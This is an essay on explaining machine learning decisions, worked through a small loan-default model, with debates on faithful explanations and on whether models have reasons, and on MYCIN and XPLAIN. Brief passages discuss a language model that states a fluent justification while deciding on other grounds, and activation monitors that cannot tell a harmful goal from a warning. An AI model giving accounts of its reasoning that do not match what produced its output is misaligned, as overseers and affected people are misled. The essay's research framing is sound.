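# Translating reasons into code and back again: the problem of explaining machine learning decisions

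## Reasons, trained models and explanations

Machine learning produces computer programs whose rules for turning inputs into outputs are derived from data instead of written by a programmer. Banks, hospitals, universities and public agencies use such programs to score loan applications, support diagnoses, rank candidates and allot benefits. People affected by these decisions usually want to know the reasons for them, but the programs contain only numbers. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that tries to explain these decisions. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) dates the field's origins to the 1980s and 1990s, when engineers wanted to understand their own systems in order to repair and improve them. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to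 a 2016 call for proposals by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

Building a decision system and explaining its decisions both involve translation, and something can be lost each time. The builder has to turn human reasons, such as that a bank should not lend to people who will be unable to repay, into something a computer can process. To explain a decision, someone has to turn what the computer processed back into a statement that a person can accept or dispute.

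### Three things people call a reason

Suppose a bank employee refuses a loan to an applicant who has missed payments on earlier debts and already owes a great deal. The question "Why did the employee refuse?" can have three kinds of answer.

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of a decision and so helps to justify it. The missed payments are plausibly a normative reason to refuse the loan, since another loan would probably cost the bank money and leave the applicant deeper in debt. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone actually based their decision. If the employee refused because of the missed payments, they are both kinds of reason. If the employee refused because they dislike the district where the applicant lives, the missed payments still favour refusal but did not motivate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives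 the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

The cause of an action can differ from both its normative and its motivating reasons. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the light of an infidelity that never took place. Nothing favoured the killing, and the fact that Othello believed in the infidelity explains it. The same can happen at a bank if a clerk puts a stranger's payment record into an applicant's file and an employee refuses the application in the light of payments the applicant never missed. There is then no normative reason to refuse on that ground. The motivating reason is the supposed fact that the applicant missed payments, and the cause is the employee's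 belief together with the clerk's mistake.

The cause of a trained model's output is whatever in the input or the model made the output what it is, whether or not that cause justifies anything. Every output has causes in this sense, but philosophers disagree about whether a model can also have motivating reasons.

Normative reasons also have weights. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, and if it will embarrass someone, that is a reason not to. When the embarrassment matters more, one ought not to tell the joke, even though it is still funny. Similarly, the applicant may have missed the payments during a long stay in hospital and may have a much better income now. The missed payments still count against the loan, but the other facts outweigh them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the metaphor of weight has limits, because several philosophers hold that reasons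 do not simply add up and that the force of a reason can change with its context.

### How training produces a rule that nobody wrote

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, define the machine learning problem in the standard way, as improving a measure of performance at some task through some kind of experience. In lending, the task is to predict who will fail to repay, and the experience is the bank's records of whether past borrowers repaid.

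Engineers first choose a type of formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a loss, which measures how far the formula's predictions are from the actual outcomes. The computer starts with arbitrary parameters, calculates a prediction for a past borrower, compares it with the outcome, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over all the training records, many times, until the loss stops falling. The engineers then measure the loss on records they kept out of training. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), this is the standard way to estimate how well a model will predict in practice.

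A very small model is enough to watch this happen. Let m = 1 if a borrower has missed payments and 0 if not, let d = 1 if the borrower has high debt and 0 if not, and let the predicted risk of default be

p = a + bm + cd + e·md

with four parameters a, b, c and e. Say that training starts with a = 0.25 and the others at zero. The computer takes up a borrower with m = d = 1 who defaulted, so that the right answer was 1. The prediction is 0.25 and the squared error is 0.56. For this borrower, raising any of the four parameters raises p by the same amount, so the computer raises all four slightly, say by 0.03 each. The prediction moves to 0.37 and the squared error drops to about 0.40. Next may come a borrower with neither mark who repaid, and this record pulls a down and leaves the other three alone.

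Now suppose that in the whole file 10% of borrowers with neither mark defaulted, 30% of those with missed payments only, 20% of those with high debt only, and 80% of those with both. Squared error is lowest when the prediction for each group equals the group's average, so the parameters settle at

p = 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.1d + 0.4md

Nobody wrote down 0.4. People chose the file, the type of formula and the measure of error, and the number followed from those choices.

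Most models in use are far larger. A neural network is a formula made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Activations are the numbers at one of the network's internal points while it processes an input. They change from one input to the next, whereas parameters stay fixed once training ends. In the small model, the closest thing to an activation is the product md, an intermediate number that is 1 for an applicant with both marks and 0 for everyone else. Some networks have billions of parameters. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes functions with millions of interdependent internal values, which may well be too complex for anyone to understand in full. Stanford Rewired's *Here's How to Build Trust in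 Algorithms* points out that no programmer specifies a concept such as "age" in a neural network. Whatever corresponds to the concept forms during training and is spread loosely over the parameters, so there may be no single place to look for it.

### The loan example

Once the small model's parameters are set, the bank can complete the lending system by adding a policy of refusing loans when p is 0.5 or more.

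| Missed payments (m) | High debt (d) | Predicted risk (p) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | refuse |

The threshold of 0.5 did not come from training. Tajouri and colleagues stress that most so-called decision systems only produce a recommendation, here a probability, which a person or a policy then turns into a decision. The applicant discussed below has both marks, so the model predicts a risk of 0.8 and the application is refused. Half of that 0.8 comes from the product term, which depends on both marks together and can defensibly be divided between them in more than one way.

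Anyone can read this whole system and check every refusal by hand, and it gives a complete account of what causes each one. But it doesn't explain why missed payments should count against anyone. The 0.2 and the 0.4 record how often earlier borrowers defaulted. The formula doesn't settle three questions about lending: whether a bank may judge this applicant by what other people with the same marks did, whether a payment missed in hospital should count like any other, and whether a one-in-two risk is too high. If m stood for "drives a red car" and the same percentages held, the arithmetic would be identical, but most people would find the refusal much harder to defend.

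*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) imagines a similar case, in which a simple and transparent procedure ranks patients waiting for an organ. It weighs accepted medical factors properly but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. A patient who understood the procedure perfectly would trust it less. Loi and colleagues make the general point that an explanation naming the features behind a decision leaves the person to assume that those features are a proper basis for judging people at all.

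According to Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons that aim to make it acceptable. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) observe in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people subject to automated decisions ask both how the outcome arose and why it is right.

Writers disagree about how explanation and justification fit together. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues, writing about law, treat an explanation as part of a justification, which must also show why the decision is the right and just one. In a survey passage that *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes as typical of AI research, a justification may or may not include how the decision came about. Court practice gives some support to the second view. Babic and colleagues note that an American appeals judge who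 reviews a ruling normally examines the reasons in the written opinion and does not ask what really moved the trial judge. Evidence of a bribe would be one exception.

### From reasons to numbers

The bank's original reason was that it should not lend to people whom the loan would probably ruin. There are four main ways to get a reason like this into a model.

A bank can express its reasons for lending decisions as labels on data. Someone marks each past loan "repaid" or "defaulted", perhaps counting any loan more than ninety days late as a default. A borrower who vanished and a borrower who paid in full a hundred days late then get the same label. The labels leave out this context, and training on them cannot restore it. The data also leaves out people the bank turned away, because they never had the chance to repay.

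The bank can also express its reason as a target to optimise. Loi and colleagues call this step the translation of a goal into something measurable, and they want institutions to publish the goal, the quantity that stands in for it, and the tests of how well the model achieves it. That quantity can diverge from the goal. A model that minimises errors in predicting default would have the same parameters and work equally well whether the bank wants to spare its customers ruin or find customers who will pay penalty fees for years without ever quite defaulting.

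The third way is to write a rule, such as "refuse anyone with missed payments and high debt". Such rules handle exceptions poorly. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026), which proposes a software architecture that works from explicit reasons, contrasts reasons with rigid rules on the ground that a stronger consideration can override a reason without eliminating it. The hospital stay can outweigh the missed payments, which still count as a reason to refuse. A rule without a clause for hospital stays cannot account for this. One remedy is to write down many reasons with an order of priority among them, but somebody has to decide that order.

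A fourth way, available for language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue it), is for developers to write the reason out in prose and train the model on it. The text can include the hospital case, the purpose and the exceptions. But this training adjusts parameters to make certain words more likely, so a model may learn to produce the bank's justification fluently while its lending decisions depend on something else. Whether that happens in a given model is an empirical question.

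### From numbers to reasons

To translate a trained model back into reasons, someone has to choose which of its numbers to report. Nobody can take in millions of them, so most methods replace the model with a simpler approximation. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these approximations to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Users have to know where the approximation stops working.

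In the loan example, removing the refused applicant's missed payments would lower the risk p by 0.6, and removing the high debt would lower it by 0.5. Both figures are correct, but adding them to predict the effect of removing both gives a risk of minus 0.3, which is impossible; the true value is 0.1. Each figure holds only when the other factor stays the same, a condition that the figures leave out.

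The numbers must then be put into words that fit the question being asked. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, ask why a certain car is red. One could answer that it reflects light of a certain wavelength, that someone painted it, or that the dealer had no other colour. All three answers are true, but which of them explains anything depends on who is asking and for what purpose. They require that an explanation be relevant to the purpose of the question and that it enable the hearer to act in a more informed way. Telling a refused applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" meets neither condition. Under their third condition, an explanation need only be approximately true.

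That leniency makes it important to distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones. A faithful explanation matches how the model actually produced its output, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often conflate the two, and that doing so is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real basis. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

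An explanation given to the refused applicant can be plausible, faithful, both or neither. "Your employment history is too irregular" is plausible but unfaithful, because the model has no input for employment. "The product term contributed 0.4" is faithful but will convince hardly anyone. "You have both missed payments and high debt, and the bank refuses people who have both" is plausible and faithful, but it doesn't justify the refusal.

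Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people which explanations are good cannot test faithfulness, because people who could tell would have to understand the model already and would then need no explanation. They also reject testing whether people work better with the explanations. They describe an imaginary tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on its outputs.

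Even a faithful explanation can mislead once people interpret it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) divides explaining behaviour into two steps, finding the cause and then interpreting it as people interpret one another's conduct. An applicant who learns that missed payments played a part in the bank's decision may well conclude that the bank considers her irresponsible, even though the model has no term for responsibility.

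Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation that is simpler than the model must leave something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a strictly faithful one will probably never be found. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and over which inputs. In the loan example, "We refused you because of your missed payments" is partly faithful, because the bank would have approved the loan without the missed payments. But it omits the applicant's debt, which is the part she can still change. If she paid off enough of it, her predicted risk would fall to 0.3 and the bank would lend.

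## Arguments about whether a computation can have reasons

When a bank employee says "We refused you because of your missed payments" about her own decision, she is giving her motivating reason. When the bank says it about a loan model's decision, it is naming a cause of the model's output. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether naming a cause can serve the same purpose as giving a motivating reason. Some hold that a model can have motivating reasons of its own, in a modest sense. Others think it hardly matters whether a model has them, as long as people can use the explanation to judge the decision.

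### Rules that people can follow but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that critics who say algorithms give no reasons often conflate two complaints. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can work through them from an input to the right output. It is nonintuitive when people can follow the rule but can't think why it should hold. One study they discuss found that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could turn that finding into a one-line hiring rule. To explain the finding, an executive at the company involved guessed that such people make active choices.

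Describing a model's rule resolves inscrutability, but resolving nonintuitiveness requires explaining why the rule is what it is, and inspecting the model does not provide that explanation. People usually rely on intuition instead. Researchers once found that a model predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk. Anyone who knew medicine could see the mistake. Hospitals treated asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively, so fewer of them died. But Selbst and Barocas point out that if the model had associated skin cancer with a lower risk instead, no doctor would have known whether to trust the pattern or discard it.

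Intuition also makes it easy for people to produce a plausible explanation for whatever pattern they think they have found. In a well-known case, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and the usual explanation is that photographers find wolves in snowy places. Selbst and Barocas admit in a footnote that while writing they disagreed about which animal had the snow, and that the story would have been equally compelling if it had been the huskies.

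Their own remedy is for developers to document what they tried, what they rejected and why. For the loan model, the bank would record why it chose to predict default and why it used these two facts. Those are the ordinary human reasons of the people who built the model.

### Explaining a model by beliefs and desires

Zerilli (2022) argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that critics ask for more than they need. When a town council bans tall buildings, it explains that it wants to protect the local parks and believes the ban will do so. Residents can dispute those reasons without examining the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that if explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are good enough for human decisions, they should by default be good enough for a machine that does the same job, since nobody can follow the workings of the human brain step by step either.

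The argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The easiest way to predict a chess computer, for example, is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Zerilli argues that a trained model's inputs and the generalisations it picked up in training can play the part that beliefs play in predicting a person, without claiming that the model literally has beliefs. The model's "desire", to produce the kind of score it was built for, is rather trivial. An explanation in these terms has to be short and has to predict what the model will do, including on new inputs, but it need not match the model's internal states.

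The loan model fits this scheme. The explanation "It believes that people with both missed payments and high debt usually default, and its job is to pick out likely defaulters" predicts all four rows of the table, and someone who knows about lending could dispute it. The wolf classifier also fits, because people who learn that it "believes" snow indicates a wolf have grounds to reject its classification.

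Zerilli cites a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid as evidence that short descriptions can capture large systems. The study examined a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. He takes it to show that age and number of previous convictions predict the tool's output, even though the tool has 137 variables. But Dressel and Farid compared accuracy, and found that a model with those two variables forecast reoffending about as well as the tool did. Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individual defendants, so the study supports Zerilli's claim less than he suggests.

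The larger difficulty is that an explanation can predict a model's decisions without identifying the factors it used. Zerilli holds that a factor was really operative if one could reliably predict the same outcome from it. Suppose that nearly everyone with high debt in the bank's town lives in one district. "The model refuses people from that district who have missed payments" would then predict almost every decision correctly, but it would be false, since moving house would not change the decision. Only a test that changes either debt or district while holding the other fixed can show which one the model uses. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. He concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but thinks it valuable if it predicts the scores.

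He could answer that his standard covers new inputs, including an indebted applicant from another district. But then the short explanation has to pass deliberate tests on unusual cases, which requires much of the faithfulness he hoped to do without. He also accepts the need for deeper explanations in some situations, including malfunctions and correlations like the one with the web browser, where people may know exactly what a system relied on but not how to interpret it.

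### Why it matters which reason was the actual one

LIME and SHAP are two of the best-known tools that approximate a model with a simpler one. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each input a score for its share in an output. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen (2023) call such explanations "insincere-by-design" because the tools look for an account consistent with a decision after the fact and present it as the basis for the decision. They don't mean that an algorithm chooses to deceive anyone.

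They imagine a law school that admits students by test score and college grades. A neural network draws a curved boundary between admission and rejection, and an explanation tool approximates it with a straight line. The line and the curve almost coincide near the average applicant. But for someone with a test score of 175, the line implies that a grade average of about 3.0 is enough, while the network requires 3.4. A rejected applicant who relied on the explanation and reapplied with a 3.0 would be rejected again. The school can draw a line that fits her case better, but it will be wrong for someone else.

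Giving different applicants different explanations does not seem insincere in itself, although Babic and Cohen treat it as evidence of insincerity. In the loan model, missed payments add 0.6 to the risk of an applicant with high debt and 0.2 to the risk of one without, so a bank that gave each applicant the figure for their own case would be telling both the truth. The bank would be at fault if it presented either figure as a rule for all applicants.

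The comparison with a court clerk has a similar weakness. A defendant who has lost a parole hearing asks why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who won parole had earned a high-school certificate in prison, and offers that as the reason, although the judge may never have thought about certificates. Unlike the clerk, LIME can run the model again on altered inputs. A clerk who could make the judge rehear the case with a certificate in the file would soon learn whether it mattered. The objection still holds in part, because a simplified summary of such reruns can be wrong, as the law school example shows.

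Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whose view Babic and Cohen discuss, doubts that the actual reason for a decision matters so much. In her view, a bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score or a short work history, whether or not it based the decision on that reason. A normative reason, in the terms used here, would be enough, because the community needs to know only whether the decision falls within its rules.

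Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two navy pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between the aircraft had grown too large, which would also be a good reason. The next time they meet cloud, the second pilot doesn't expect the leader to slow down, and they may collide. Anyone who has to plan around future decisions needs to know the reason that will operate again. A rejected borrower needs to know it too, as does a court looking for discrimination. A judge who cites lack of remorse only when sentencing Black defendants may have a legitimate reason in each case, so the discrimination is visible only in the pattern across cases.

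Blame depends on actual reasons too. Doctors who order needless tests to inflate the bill are still to blame even if one test happens to find a tumour. Babic and Cohen apply this to algorithms. They think people can sensibly resent an algorithm, though they leave most of that argument for later work. Actual reasons still matter if resenting a formula seems odd, because whether a hospital deserves blame for its software depends partly on what the software did.

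### Reasons as commitments

The legal theorist Frederick Schauer explained in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that an inconsistent reason is disturbing because a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. A bank that says "we refused you because you missed payments" is applying a principle, and it commits itself, at least provisionally, to counting missed payments against other people too. It can make exceptions, but it must then explain how those cases differ.

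Applicants can therefore test a stated reason by reading it as a rule and checking it against other cases. In the loan example, "You missed payments" fails because the bank lends to people who missed payments but have little debt, while "You missed payments and have high debt" passes. A feature attribution such as "missed payments: 0.6" describes one output and doesn't commit anyone to treating the next applicant in a particular way. So it may be an accurate statement of cause and still not do what people expect of a reason.

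In *Algorithmic Explainability and Legal Reasoning* (2022), Zsolt Ződi, also writing about law, observes that someone has to translate norms and facts into data before an algorithm can use them. He argues that the output should be translated back into a legal justification, which restores the general rule and applies it to the facts of the case. For the refused applicant, it might read: "The bank does not lend where default is at least as likely as repayment. You have missed payments and high debt. Of earlier borrowers with both, 80% defaulted. The bank therefore refuses the loan."

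This letter is better than most that banks send, and every line of it corresponds to something in the system. It also states an inference that is only implicit in the formula, from what other borrowers did to what this one will do, so the applicant can challenge it. With a large network, however, someone has to write the middle steps of the argument without being able to read them from the model. Lawyers can write a respectable justification for almost any outcome, so an explanation in legal form can still be invented, and the translator needs separate evidence of what produced the output.

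### The person who has to answer for the decision

A person often makes the final decision with a model's advice. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) describes Herbert, a human resources manager who has put an applicant called April among his top three candidates. The hiring system ranks her in the top ten but not the top three. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for his view, including her grades and her work abroad. The system may have detected something he missed, for instance that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Or it may be biased against Black women such as April.

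Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which situation he is in, so either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that this undermines his moral responsibility. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the description that matters. Herbert knows that he would be rejecting April, but not whether he would be discriminating against her. If he overruled the system, he wouldn't know whether he was harming his company.

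Even if such disagreements are rare, a system whose advice counts only when Herbert already agrees with it is of no use to him. Baum and colleagues accept that he can sometimes settle a disagreement by following whichever of the two has the better record, though it is often hard to establish who has been better at picking the best applicant.

To settle the disagreement, Herbert has to find out whether he and the system are using different facts, for example about April's work experience, or agree on the facts but differ about what counts for or against her and how much. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother paid a bribe. The bribe could count against April directly, or it could merely cancel the credit she would otherwise get for her degree. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change would have altered the decision, doesn't distinguish these cases, because "Without the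 bribe, the system would have recommended her" is true in both. Baum and colleagues therefore want reason explanations that state which facts counted, how strongly, and which ones changed the force of others.

The product term in the loan formula can mean that missed payments make debt more worrying, or that debt makes missed payments more worrying. The same four numbers therefore fit the view of an employee who thinks the real problem is debt and that of a colleague who thinks it is unreliability. The formula specifies how the two facts combine, but not which is the reason and which strengthens it.

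Baum and colleagues define motivating reasons by function, so a system can have them without awareness. Information counts as a motivating reason if it plays the right part in producing the output. They require an explanation to cite information that contributed to the output, and they rule out confabulation, a sincere-sounding account that is not based on what happened. They also admit that a neural network may contain no reasoning process, or one that people could never grasp. In that case they would accept a simpler model that behaves similarly near the decision in question, and they give LIME as an example. Babic and Cohen call this kind of explanation insincere. How much the two sides differ in practice depends on how closely the simpler model matches the original, which has to be measured.

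*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) rejects the label "reason explanation" for explanations of AI decisions. Someone who gives a reason explanation should be able to answer further questions about why something seemed to favour the decision, which assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. If asked why missed payments bothered her, the bank employee may talk about the bank's losses or about a cousin who went bankrupt. For the loan model, there is no further answer beyond the default rates in the file. The paper recommends calling such explanations causal, because talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on a system too much.

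In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend attributing practical reasons and reasoning to AI systems. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. The 2022 paper suggests that this success might matter because a system that gives good recommendations across many situations is responding to the facts that favour them, and so is not merely lucky. The inference is stronger when the situations are more varied, since a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow in the background can work well on a narrow set of photographs and still misclassify a husky in snow.

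Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that complexity alone does not prevent a system from having reasons. Marchettoni follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that being a rational agent means taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. An AI system that can do this qualifies, however complex its internal workings. The loan model does not, because nobody can challenge it and get an answer. A language model that defends and revises its claims in conversation is a much better candidate. But skill in this practice does not show that the reasons a system offers are the ones that shaped its decision, and the same is true of people.

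### Working out which beliefs and goals to attribute

Even if a model can have beliefs and goals, someone has to find out which ones it has. Philosophers call the general problem radical interpretation. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist's observations fit both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as translations. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson added that an interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, since an odd remark may come from an odd belief or from an odd use of words. In a 1974 paper with the same title, David Lewis asked how the physical facts about a person could settle what that person believes, wants and means.

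In the loan example, someone who sees only approvals and refusals likewise cannot tell a high estimate of risk from a low tolerance for it. A model that put the risk at 0.4 for applicants with both marks, combined with a policy of refusing at 0.35, would make the same four decisions as the real one. Telling the two apart requires looking inside the system and finding the 0.8.

Davidson's remedy was charity, meaning that the interpreter should assume the speaker is mostly right and mostly rational. Charity is risky when interpreting machines. A charitable interpreter of the wolf classifier would conclude that it recognises wolves, and would miss that it relies on snow in the background.

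David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, since this is the main way people understand one another. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be, or having some degree of confidence that it is. The central challenge he sets is to build a tool for "thought logging", which would record all of a system's relevant propositional attitudes over time.

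Many researchers who study the insides of networks look instead for concepts, meaning patterns of activations associated with a topic. Suppose a monitor shows that "kill" and "humans" are active. The system might be representing that it will kill humans or that it must never kill humans. The same concepts fit both, just as "dog", "bites" and "man" fit both a dog biting a man and a man biting a dog. Even the complete proposition "This system will kill humans" would be ambiguous, because it could be a goal, a belief about a danger to avert, or a line in a story that the system is summarising. Lending systems have a milder form of the same ambiguity. "This applicant will keep paying late" could be a worry or, if the bank depends on income from penalty fees, a goal.

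Even a perfect thought log would not show which attitudes caused a decision. Davidson pointed out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that people can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without acting for that reason. The bank employee may believe that the applicant missed payments and also dislike the applicant's district. A log would list both attitudes, but the employee's motivating reason is the one that produced the refusal. An account of a model's reasons therefore needs causal evidence as well as a correct reading of content.

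### How well people know their own reasons

Defenders of opaque models often say that critics apply a double standard, because people don't know their own reasons either. There is good evidence that they sometimes don't. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The share of shoppers who picked each pair rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%), so position had a large effect. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied its effect when asked directly.

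Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour using common theories about what would plausibly cause it. In one experiment they reviewed, participants judged a job applicant and then said which facts about her had influenced them. For most of the judgements, the participants' answers matched the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the facts described, and had little to do with the measured influence of each fact.

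Ben Newell and David Shanks criticized the stocking study in 2014, arguing that the shoppers may have compared each pair with the one before and kept the later one when they saw no difference. Position would then affect the result even though no shopper based a decision on it, so not reporting it would not be much of a failure.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2005 by secretly swapping what people had chosen. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants detected about a quarter of the swaps at most. Otherwise they usually explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the face they had rejected had. The researchers called the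 effect choice blindness. Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found a similar effect in moral opinions in 2012. They secretly reversed statements in a questionnaire that participants had just filled in, and 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

These results count against demanding that machine explanations come with the reliable insight into their own origins that people supposedly have. They give less support to allowing machine explanations to be as loose as human ones. The experiments involved quick choices with little at stake, and they don't show how often a loan officer working from a file and written criteria is wrong about her own reasons. They also didn't measure any machine explanations, so they can't show that human and machine explanations are equally good.

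Unlike the participants, the experimenters could identify the real influence, because they had arranged the stockings or swapped the photographs. The same kind of test is much easier on a trained model. A bank can run its model a thousand times on one application with a single fact changed, but nobody can test a judge this way, because the judge would remember the first hearing.

Babic and Cohen make a related argument from the principle that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If judges cannot find out what really led them to a decision, the law has to tolerate some insincerity in their opinions. A bank that uses a simple model has no such excuse, because it can state exactly what produced each decision. A bank that uses a large neural network has a stronger excuse, but it chose the network. Babic and Cohen accept that simpler models will sometimes be less accurate, and they do not propose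 a general ban on opaque ones. They want a presumption in favour of models that people can read, and they think the case for insisting on such models is strongest in criminal justice and organ allocation.

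## Systems built from reasons written as rules or concepts

Engineers have often tried to avoid having to recover a model's reasons by building the reasons in. In the 1970s they wrote down experts' rules. Later they trained neural networks that started from such rules, and more recently they have trained networks to base each decision on concepts that people have named.

### MYCIN and what its rules left out

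MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections and antibiotics. It used several hundred if-then rules collected from specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints Rule 009 in both code and English. Under this rule, if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Every rule combined elements from a library of 60, and each element had an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a sentence.

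MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, then for the facts those rules needed, and it asked the doctor for facts that no rule could supply. The doctor could respond to any question by typing WHY. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. Typing WHY displayed Rule 037, under which an infection from outside the hospital would point to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moved one step up the chain, to the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. Typing HOW moved down the chain, to the grounds for a conclusion. When the doctor asked how MYCIN had established one of the organism's properties, it cited Rule 027, and it printed "You said so" for the staining result, which the doctor had supplied.

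These explanations were faithful, because the program assembled them from the rules it had run and a record of which ones had succeeded. They were much less useful for teaching. William Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and described the difficulties in a 1983 article that he later reprinted as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN didn't contain this reason and didn't need it to apply the rule, because the causal steps are the same for every child.

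The rules also left out the strategy behind them. MYCIN checked some diagnoses before others only because it tried its rules in the order people had entered them. Elsewhere the order followed an expert's plan that nobody had recorded. Some rules also included conditions that were not evidence for their conclusions. One rule applied to alcoholic patients over 17, and the age condition was there only because the people who wrote the rule assumed that children are not alcoholics.

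Even the certainty factors were ambiguous. Clancey found that they generally mixed the probability of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing a treatment. In the loan example, this would be like merging the predicted risk with the bank's threshold.

Asking the experts did not always help, because doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, and some of the explanations they had learned were wrong. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria as eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, but it remains a good memory aid. A decade later Clancey had lowered his expectations of rule justifications. He wrote in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that they help people to understand later why someone wrote a rule, and to improve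 it, but do not prove it correct.

### Keeping the programmer's reasons

William Swartout tried to preserve the missing justifications in a system called XPLAIN. His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The old version produced explanations by translating its code into English. When asked how it had accounted for a patient's thyroid condition, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added the condition to several lists. A doctor had to guess that this meant a smaller dose. Swartout wrote in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that a program can work without the knowledge that justifies it, just as someone can bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

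XPLAIN started from a collection of facts about causes, for example that low potassium and digitalis can both provoke a dangerous heart rhythm. It also had a separate collection of treatment principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient with a condition that worsens its harmful effects. An automatic programmer combined the two to write major parts of the advisor, and recorded how each general goal had led to specific steps. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, it could use that record to explain the danger.

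The justification was faithful in a way that a comment added to finished code is not, because the automatic programmer would not have written the potassium check without the fact about potassium. But people had to supply every fact and principle, including how to combine them. For example, someone had to specify that a patient with both low potassium and high calcium needs two dose reductions rather than one, since this does not follow from either fact alone. Swartout's demonstration covered three conditions that increase sensitivity to digitalis, and he presented sample explanations but did not test whether they helped doctors. His method also cannot justify a pattern that a computer finds in data if nobody understands the pattern.

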